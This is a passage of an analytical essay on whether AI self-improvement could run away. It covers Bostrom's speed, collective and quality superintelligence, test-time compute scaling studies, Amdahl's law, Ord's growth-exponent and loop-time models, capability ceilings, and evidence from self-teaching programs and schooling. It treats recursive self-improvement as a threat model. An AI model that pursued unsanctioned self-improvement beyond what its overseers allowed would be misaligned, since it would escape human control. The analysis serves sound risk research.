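It is less clear whether an ordinary person with enough time could match a genius. *Re: Genius dogs* (Hara Ra, 1997) quotes a mailing-list post in which the programmer Hal Finney argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he thought. Hall reported the common view that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen in any amount of time. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. But he concluded that if human intelligence is universal, meaning that it can improve itself without limit, machines will differ from people "quantitatively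 and not qualitatively". The two positions are compatible, because Hall's best example of universality was the scientific community as a whole, and he thought the average individual might fall just short of universality. Nobody can test these claims by experiment, so they all rest on intuition.

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) gave a playful answer to the dog problem, four years after Vinge posed it. He proposed training twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, the simplest kind of general-purpose computer. Each dog responds to a coloured light by pressing with a paw. Software copies of the dogs then run on an enormous computer, and the majority decides each step, so a bored dog's mistakes do no harm. Given enough speed, the dogs can run any program, including a simulation of a human genius.

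The trick works in principle, but it needs enormous speed. If the dogs could manage one multiplication a second, which is far too optimistic, a million-fold speed-up would reduce Nemotron 3 Ultra's 1,700 years per token to about 15 hours. It is also hard to credit the dogs with the result. Yudkowsky considered a person who can't understand linear algebra but who simulates the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann understands linear algebra, but the person still doesn't. The ability is in the tape, just as it is in the dogs' program, which the speed-up made usable but someone still had to supply.

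The reverse case is a brilliant mind that runs slowly. Vinge mentioned in passing that engineers might get a human-level mind out of weak hardware if they accepted one that was "literally slow". Suppose that von Neumann's mind ran at a thousandth of its normal speed. A proof that once took him four hours would take more than five months. He could not hold a conversation, and he would fail every timed test. An average mathematician would beat him at anything with a deadline, but might never find that proof. On Chalmers's definition, his intelligence is unchanged. An employer would probably consider him less intelligent, and for most tasks that would be a reasonable judgment.

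### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom later replaced Vinge's two categories with three. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than people, or better at what they already do.

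Bostrom says that the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) differ in "direct reach", meaning that they suit different tasks. A fast mind suits a long proof in which each step depends on the one before it, and a crowd suits sorting a million documents. Someone thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Discovering an idea that no human brain could hold would take a qualitatively better mind.

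Bostrom nevertheless gives all three the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend a few thousand subjective years on the theory of intelligence and then build a better mind. A slow genius could design faster hardware, although a five-year project would take 5,000 years at a thousandth of normal speed. The claim depends on the starting mind being good enough at research, since dogs could never design a better mind on their own, however fast they thought. It also sets no limit on how long creating the others would take. A fast mind that builds a better one improves quality through redesign, so equal indirect reach is compatible with Chalmers's view that speed alone adds no intelligence.

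### How speed turns into better answers

A faster mind can give better answers without building anything or changing its design, which is an argument against a sharp line between thinking faster and thinking better. It can use the extra time to search more possibilities, reason in more steps or make more attempts.

Chess shows most clearly how thinking faster can amount to thinking better. A short program can play perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game and choosing the best one, but no computer is fast enough to run it. If the same program has time to look only a few moves ahead, it plays badly, and with more time it looks further ahead and plays better. In a fixed time, its level of play therefore depends entirely on its speed. Many AI programs work this way, and Hutter calls them anytime algorithms because they give better results with more computation. In theory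 the pattern extends to every kind of decision. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter describes, uses a fixed procedure to make the best possible decision in any situation, but it needs infinite computation. The slow-motion test also fails for search, because a person could follow every step of a long chess calculation and still not see why the final move was right.

Longer reasoning works in a similar way. Most people can't multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but on paper they can add the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 to get 99,242. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate results, and each new token gives the network another pass over everything it has written so far.

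The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, fifty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 92 percent. This gain requires that the chance on each attempt be above zero and that someone or something can recognize the right answer. If the model picks its most frequent answer, and the right one comes up 30 percent of the time while a particular wrong one comes up 40 percent of the time, more attempts make it more likely to pick the wrong answer.

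*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets substantially improved language models' results, but the size of the improvement varied sharply between benchmarks. The scoring method favours extra computation, because a run gets credit once any of its submissions is correct and keeps it whatever it submits later. The paper also warns that when a larger budget brings no improvement, the test's set-up may be the reason, and a different scaffold or other tools might produce larger gains.

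In mathematics, the limit depends on how hard the problems are. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models. On two easier sets of problems, GSM8K and MATH500, accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per question. On harder ones, such as the 2025 AIME competition, it kept rising up to much higher levels of computation. The paper concludes that extra computation cannot enable a model to solve a problem beyond its reasoning ability. But each point on the paper's curves is a different model, so the results are weaker evidence about what one model gains from more time.

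Two other tests varied the budget while keeping the model the same. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gave an agent the same questions with increasingly large limits on the text it could accumulate, and defined a plateau as the point after which the next increase brought no statistically significant gain. Qwen3-235B reached this plateau at 112,000 tokens on search tasks, though the exact figure depends on how far apart the tested limits are. In cybersecurity, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that success rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

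A plateau on one test need not hold for other models. Half a year later, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly. In its tests of defensive security work, however, more spending and more tool use brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals.

Thinking longer helps least when the model is missing a fact. A model that never learned when an obscure composer was born can't work out the date, although it could look it up with a search tool. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini could produce more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percent on one set of questions when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, and nothing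 more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6 percent on another set when its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smaller budget had cut it off before it finished. Some models, including GPT-5 mini, made up more false answers when they thought for longer.

Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests, so longer reasoning does harm only under particular conditions.

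These results support a different distinction from the one Chalmers stipulated. For any system and task, one can plot a curve of accuracy against computation. Faster hardware moves the system further along its curve in the same time, which improves its answers where the curve is steep but only delivers the same answers sooner where it is flat. Raising the plateau requires something else, such as new knowledge, better training, a new design or a tool that supplies missing information. The measured plateau also depends on the scaffolds and tools used in the test, so it may be lower than the system could reach with better ones.

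### What speed buys when the world is slow

Even a mind on the steep part of its curve has to wait for things that thinking can't hurry. Yudkowsky discusses the objection that fast thought may be useless without fast sensors and fast hands. Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work on processors inspired, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

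1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-month research project consists of seven months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, with no overlap, then f is 0.7. A mind 1,000 times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of 1 / (0.3 + 0.0007), or about 3.3.

| Speed of thought | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 7 months | 3 months | 10 months | 1 |
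| 2 times | 3.5 months | 3 months | 6.5 months | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3 weeks | 3 months | 3.7 months | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times | 5 hours | 3 months | 3 months | 3.3 |
| unlimited | none | 3 months | 3 months | 3.3 |

Most of the benefit of faster thinking comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, which saves more than six months. A further hundredfold increase saves only about three weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, the mind also spends nearly all its time waiting, and a three-month wait feels like 250 years.

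The calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same, but a mind with 250 years to spare would have good reason to change them. It could plan each experiment more carefully, get more out of the data or replace some of the tests with calculations. If better planning halved the waiting, the project would take a month and a half and the overall speed-up would double to about 6.6. Here, too, thinking faster would have led to better decisions. How far this can go depends on the field. In AI research, many experiments are computations, so faster chips could shorten them directly. But a biologist who needs to know how a drug affects mice over a month must wait a month for the first answer, unless she can learn the same thing without the mice.

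## When improvement feeds on itself

An AI that thinks faster may finish a research project sooner, which is a single gain. But if the project was to improve the AI itself, the improved version can do the next project better, and the gains may build on one another. This growth keeps speeding up under some conditions, but under others it becomes very slow, even though each version is better than the last.

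### Effort and resistance

Bostrom described progress as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. Bostrom assesses recalcitrance separately for content, hardware and algorithms. He thinks it may be very low for content, because civilization has already produced the content and a capable AI could read the whole internet quickly. It may also be low for hardware, since a project with money can buy much more. He finds algorithms hard to judge, but their recalcitrance could be very low if only one insight were missing.

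One member of the reading group asked why an AI would reach human level without first reading most of the internet. This objection has held up for content, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do research. Spare hardware and unread text are also one-time gains, which don't help with the next improvement once an AI has used them up.

A runaway therefore needs optimization power to rise as the AI improves. Bostrom expects this after what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary product is from crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005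 times as fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Bostrom's ratio doesn't specify how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves, which greatly affects how fast its intelligence grows. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out two possibilities for an AI whose intelligence, I, starts at 1 and whose effort on itself always equals I. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 148 after five years. If recalcitrance rises in step with I, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, so intelligence rises by 1 a year and reaches 6 over the same period.

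Bostrom considered a more explosive case, in which he took past progress to show intelligence doubling every 18 months. If human effort was constant, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once the AI supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to the square of its intelligence, and with the same starting values intelligence would become infinite after one year. This case depends on treating growth in computing power as growth in intelligence. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that better hardware has historically raised intelligence less than proportionally, so intelligence did not double every 18 months.

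### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky similarly asked how large the returns are when an AI invests its cognitive work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more cognitive work, which it can invest again.

Yudkowsky started from a simpler process, the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. With an average below 1, it would have levelled off. The reaction was slow because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the return per neutron would have been the same, but the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, because each round would have been shorter.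 The example separates the return per round from the length of a round, which are easy to confuse, though Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

He then sketched three outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns rise only with the logarithm of effort. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gains log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 units. Adding these to its effort raises the next return only to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above break-even, as they have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are well above break-even and the rounds are short.

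Past improvements have followed very different curves. Chess programs need exponentially more computation to search steadily deeper, and their ratings rise only linearly. Intel put exponentially more money and labour into chip research, and its chips improved exponentially at a faster rate than the investment grew. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all of these cases, since each curve depends on the process that produced it. If he is right, learning, hardware and redesign may each follow a different curve, and a trend in one is weak evidence about the others.

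### The growth exponent

A simple equation covers many of these possibilities:

rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here A is the AI's capability, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists commonly use this form because changing p alone can produce very different kinds of growth. The table shows how A grows when it starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

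| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 years | 6.3 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 12 | 148 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the pattern. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. When p is 1, every doubling takes about 8.3 months, which is exponential growth. When p is 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before. These times add up to exactly five years, so capability doubles infinitely many times before reaching the five-year point, which mathematicians call a singularity. When p is 1.1, the singularity comes after ten years.

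Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. People who use such models usually mean that the curve fits for a while and that something stops the growth before the singularity. Even a curve that fits only briefly could describe a very large rise. In the example, capability goes from 98 to 3,125 in the fourth year alone.

In the equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. But Ord points out that if the rate of improvement is A × log A, capability grows faster than any exponential and never becomes infinite. Starting from 2.7, it would be about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. This could happen if there are A AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to log A, because each can use the others' results. In continuous models, only a narrow range of formulas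 behaves this way, and Ord thinks small losses from duplicated work could easily push a real process out of that range.

### Crowded laboratories and harder ideas

To estimate p, Ord and others start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

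The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ. If λ is 0.7, twice as many people produce only 1.62 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 percent for the same number of researchers. With a fixed human workforce, growth is therefore slower than exponential whenever β is above zero.

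Suppose now that AIs do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software and C the amount of computation available. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with

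p = 1 + λ − β

With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, p is 1.2, as in the last column of the table. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.62. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 1.41. The growth rate ends up 15 percent higher, so the next doubling is faster. Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

In this derivation A is efficiency, so AI research becomes more plentiful without any AI becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if nothing else holds the research back. The equation omits other possible limits that Chan and colleagues list, including the computation needed for experiments, the supply of training data and any tasks that AIs cannot do.

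Researchers use the letter r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) define it as λ/β, the returns to research. From here on, r means only λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For three subfields of AI research, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

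The two numbers are related by

p − 1 = β × (r − 1)

so both thresholds are 1, and p and r always cross it together. Away from the threshold they can be far apart. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.4 and p is 1.2, and capability becomes infinite after five years. With λ at 0.07 and β at 0.05, r is still 1.4, but p is only 1.02, and on the same starting values infinity is fifty years away. The value of r shows whether growth accelerates, but it takes β and the current pace as well to work out how fast.

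### Loops take time

In the growth equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord's main objection is that real feedback loops take time, because a laboratory has to design and train a model before that model can help develop its successor.

If p stays at 1.2 but capability rises in yearly steps, each adding A^1.2, it never becomes infinite. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and then 76 after five years, when the continuous version is infinite. It passes 300,000 after ten years and is finite at every later date, because a finite number of steps has each added a finite amount. The growth is still faster than exponential, since capability doubles in the first year and almost triples in the fifth. Yearly steps also slow exponential growth, reducing capability after five years from 148 to 32, but that growth remains exponential.

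Ord defines generation time as the time it takes to go once round the loop. He proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the generation times of all the loops add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In Chalmers's example, where each machine designs its successor in half the time its predecessor needed, infinitely many loops would fit into four years. Even if each loop added just 1 to capability, capability would be infinite at the end of the fourth year.

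Loop times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite. The first thousand loops take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. However large the gain per loop, capability never becomes infinite at any date. This holds even in one of Ord's examples, where each loop multiplies capability by 2 to the power of A.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for the idea-production model. If software improvements start to help with research only after a fixed delay, however short, capability never reaches infinity in finite time. With their illustrative numbers, the model without a delay reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had become 100 times as efficient would be 10,000 times as efficient 6.4 months later,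 and 100 million times after another 6.4 months. The proof assumes that the delay applies to all of the feedback, so it does not cover a system that can also improve itself instantaneously in some way.

For most practical purposes, growth like that would be as alarming as a true singularity. Improvement runs away if it keeps increasing its own rate, as it does in both the stepped example and the delayed model. Ord does not claim that slower loops make self-improvement safe. He notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

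### From seconds to decades

Generation times differ enormously between the parts of an AI. At the short end of Ord's range, an agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds. A better pretraining method takes months to develop and use. At the long end, replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades.

Chan and colleagues similarly contrast software, which a laboratory can use in research almost as soon as it improves, with hardware, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. But some software loops are slow too, because a training run can take three months or more. Laboratories might avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, or by finding methods that need less training to reach a given level. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far either approach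 could go.

The shortest loops may also be the least powerful. Ord expects an agent that only rewrites its scaffold to make some gains and then stall, though this is his judgement, not an experimental result. If he is right, the relevant generation time is that of the slowest part that must change for improvement to continue, and an agent could run thousands of faster loops and still be stalled until that part changes.

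He also thinks it very unlikely that any of these times can shrink to zero. Suppose the first loop takes 26 weeks, and each loop raises capability by 10 percent and takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With no lower limit on loop time, capability would reach infinity after five years. If no loop can take less than a week, the process reaches that floor after 31 loops and about 4.8 years, with capability at 19 times its starting level. At five years, capability is about 45 times its starting level.

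Once the loop time reaches its floor, growth stops accelerating and becomes steadily exponential, but the rate can be very high. In the example, capability rose by about 21 percent in the first year, from two loops of six months or slightly less. At one loop a week, it rises about 142-fold every year. Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible: slow exponential growth while people do the research, acceleration as machines shorten the loop, fast exponential growth at the floor, and finally a levelling off. If each loop added a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage, growth at the floor would only be linear.

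### Ceilings

The levelling off could come from several limits, and Ord lists six:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same computation.
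- The available training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
- The first system may have limitations of its own that stall the process before it meets any of these.

As the list shows, an intelligence explosion could end before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, so the result need not be the almost perfect reasoner that people sometimes imagine. Two explosions could also end at different levels if they started from different kinds of system.

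Benthall made a stronger claim, that ceilings would prevent an explosion from starting. He considered an AI that predicts events by Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. It starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it as data arrives. Such an AI can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior would also help, but Benthall argued that the AI has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data. Only better data has no known bound, and the AI has to interact with the world to get it. He concluded that an AI could not go far by rewriting its own algorithms and would need faster hardware and better data first.

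Benthall's argument shows that the ceilings exist but not how high they are. A system that is a million times less efficient than it could be can improve a great deal before it reaches the limit of perfect calculation. His point about priors is also weaker than it looks, because in meta-learning a network can learn the prior for one task from other tasks. His remarks on data hold up better. An AI that lacks a fact about the world cannot obtain it by redesigning itself, and how quickly it can gather new facts depends on its environment.

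### What to measure

All of this treats capability as a number, but people who model self-improvement disagree about which number to use. The same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another, as with the score S in Wang and colleagues' argument. In chess, the Elo scale is a logarithm of playing strength, so if a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

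But Ord shows that if A reaches infinity at a certain date, so does log A. In the example with p at 1.2, both become infinite after five years, although log A is much smaller than A until then. Researchers who only want to know whether a process has a singularity can therefore use either scale.

A measure that can reach infinity can mislead when another measure of the same progress cannot. An AI that stops making mistakes on some kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, but its score on that task has risen only from, say, 99 to 100 percent. Ord thinks a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR has a similar weakness. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with an infinite horizon would handle tasks like those in the test at any length, but it might still be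 poor at learning on the job or inventing anything new. Unlimited effective compute may not be enough either. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and extra computation may do little where no such check exists.

For a feedback loop, the most useful way to measure A is by how much it raises the productivity of AI research. A chess program, for example, could keep getting stronger at chess without making the next chess program any easier to write.

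Even with a good measure, it would be hard to tell whether a singularity lay ahead. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is faster than exponential, but a quantity that kept growing in this pattern would never reach infinity in a finite time. Whether a process does so depends on its entire future course, and slow growth now could speed up later. Ord therefore treats a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that laboratories might have to report their generation times as well.

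Distinguishing acceleration from steady growth is easier, but it can still take a long time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see to tell the two apart with a 5 percent chance of error, in the version of their model without a delay. If each improvement raises capability by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. The calculation also assumes that the observer already knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed things up, which nobody knows outside a model.

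### Three questions for each route

Three questions help to decide whether learning, hardware improvement or redesign could produce a runaway.

1. Do gains on this route raise the rate of further gains? The improvement has to help produce the next improvement, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. In the idea-production model, this means that λ is greater than β.
2. How short can the loop get? The answer depends on the slowest step that the next improvement has to wait for, which might be a few seconds of editing, a training run or the construction of a chip factory.
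3. Where is the ceiling? If it is only slightly above the AI's present level, even a fast loop with strong feedback will soon run out of room.

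## How far a system can get by teaching itself

Learning is the easiest route to test against the three questions, because people have been building programs that try to teach themselves for half a century. In the purest case, a system's architecture, training algorithm and chips stay fixed, and nobody gives it new material to learn from. It can then improve only through its own attempts and the feedback it gets on them from its environment.

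### Programs that ran out of steam

AM, a program Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s, started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and some 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting variations on them. It progressed from sets to numbers, then to multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every whole number has only one factorization into primes. After that, it found little of interest. Lenat suspected that rules suited to sets worked poorly on numbers, so he let his next program, Eurisko, vary its rules as well as its concepts. Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, but its progress slowed too.

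Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why. AM stored each concept as a short program, and a small change to a short program about sets often produced another meaningful idea. As the definitions grew longer, most changes produced nonsense. Hall calls this a search-limited ceiling on complexity and finds the same ceiling in genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation. If each step towards an idea offers ten choices and only one is useful, finding an idea four steps away takes up to 10,000 trials, and finding one twelve steps away takes up to a trillion.

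By Hall's account, other early systems did no better. Those that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when someone programmed them. He also argues that although cats teach their kittens and chimpanzees learn many skills, chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. People learn in phases and then settle into a stable adult understanding.

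The most general argument against unlimited learning that Hall discusses concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Any set of observations fits infinitely many rules, so a learner without preferences could not predict anything. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn. Hall's opponents conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in the range of things it can learn.

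Yudkowsky discussed a related argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example is a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for one coin and wrong for every other. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

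(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads in a row. If the true probability is 0.73, the rule's estimate comes close to it within a few hundred flips, and the rule can learn any other fixed bias too. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the estimate settles near 1/3, while a person soon predicts every flip.

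In the example, Laplace's rule has a limit that no amount of data can raise, as the inductive-bias argument predicts. But it is far more general than the first rule, and its generality causes only a short delay. A fixed design therefore limits what a system can learn, but the limit may be very high. Hall answers that people acquire much of their general bias through experience, and that a scientific community can try many biases until one fits. He also points out that if the argument from AM held everywhere, evolution, which searches and builds on what it finds, should have stalled at single-celled life.

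### Chollet's limit and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that people with exceptional IQs do not achieve exceptional control over their circumstances. He concluded that the environment is now the bottleneck, so improving the brain alone would achieve as little as speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

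Yudkowsky accepted that every learner needs some experience, but not that it must need a lot. An AI might take three days or three decades to master an octopus's body, and Chollet's argument is consistent with either. He also rejected the comparison with exceptional people, because Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's and was neither 100 times larger nor 10,000 times faster. Judging what humans can do by looking at unusually clever chimpanzees would be equally misleading. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after three days of playing against itself.

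AlphaGo Zero is a good answer to the claim that a learner cannot outgrow its culture, but its environment was unusually convenient. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero needed only computation to gain experience. Yudkowsky wrote that civilization also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since it did not learn from aliens. But people had to test their ideas about crops, medicines and bridges in the physical world, where results took seasons or years. Chollet's point still holds as a claim about the time and resources needed to gain experience, which differ enormously between subjects.

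Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether civilization's learning has sped up. Chollet called its progress linear. Yudkowsky answered that world output has grown exponentially, though he broadly agreed that recent science had not accelerated, which he blamed on bureaucracy. Neither observation shows the effect of learning alone, because the number of people doing the work also grew.

### What schooling does for people

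Schools provide evidence about learners whose basic design stays the same. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people. Children who score high on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate the effect of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only three research designs that reduce this problem.

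| Design | Who is compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Control for an earlier test | people with similar early scores and different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| Change of policy | people with and without an extension of compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Age cutoff for entry | children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 IQ points |

The largest figure comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of whether this gain lasts into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). The smallest figure may still be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that unreliable tests are a serious weakness in the first design, and that the effect of higher education shrinks after correcting for them. Two pupils may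 both score 110 when one would usually score 105 and the other 115. The second is more likely to go to university, and would have scored higher later even without it.

The policy changes give the most convincing evidence that schooling itself raises scores. Norway lengthened compulsory schooling by two years in the 1960s, at different times in different places, and an extra year raised young men's scores by about 3.7 points. But such reforms affect only pupils who would otherwise have left early. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up over many years, and they thought the gain per year might shrink, whereas it would have to grow for learning to run away.

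It is also unclear what schooling improves. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g, or general ability. If schooling raised g, the score on each test would rise in proportion to how much that test depends on g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, checked this in 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten mental tests at about 70. The model that fitted best had no path from education to g. It linked education directly to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for stories, but not to the other three, which involved holding and reordering items in the mind.

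Other results suggest broader effects. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling raised working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie, Bates and Plomin, 2014) compared identical twins, who share their genes and usually their home. Differences in reading ability within a pair predicted later differences in intelligence, on both verbal and nonverbal tests. Reading may be an exception among skills because so much other learning depends on it.

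Most training has narrower benefits. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, as when algebra helps with geometry, from far transfer, as when algebra helps with Chinese. They pooled results from 21,968 people who had practised memory tasks, video games, music or chess. They found near transfer, but far transfer was only about 0.12 of a standard deviation, or roughly 2 IQ points. It fell to zero after they corrected for unpublished results and compared the trainees only with people doing some other activity. These programmes were much shorter than a school career, but the results make it unlikely that practising one thing generally makes people better at learning everything else.

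### Generate, check, train, repeat

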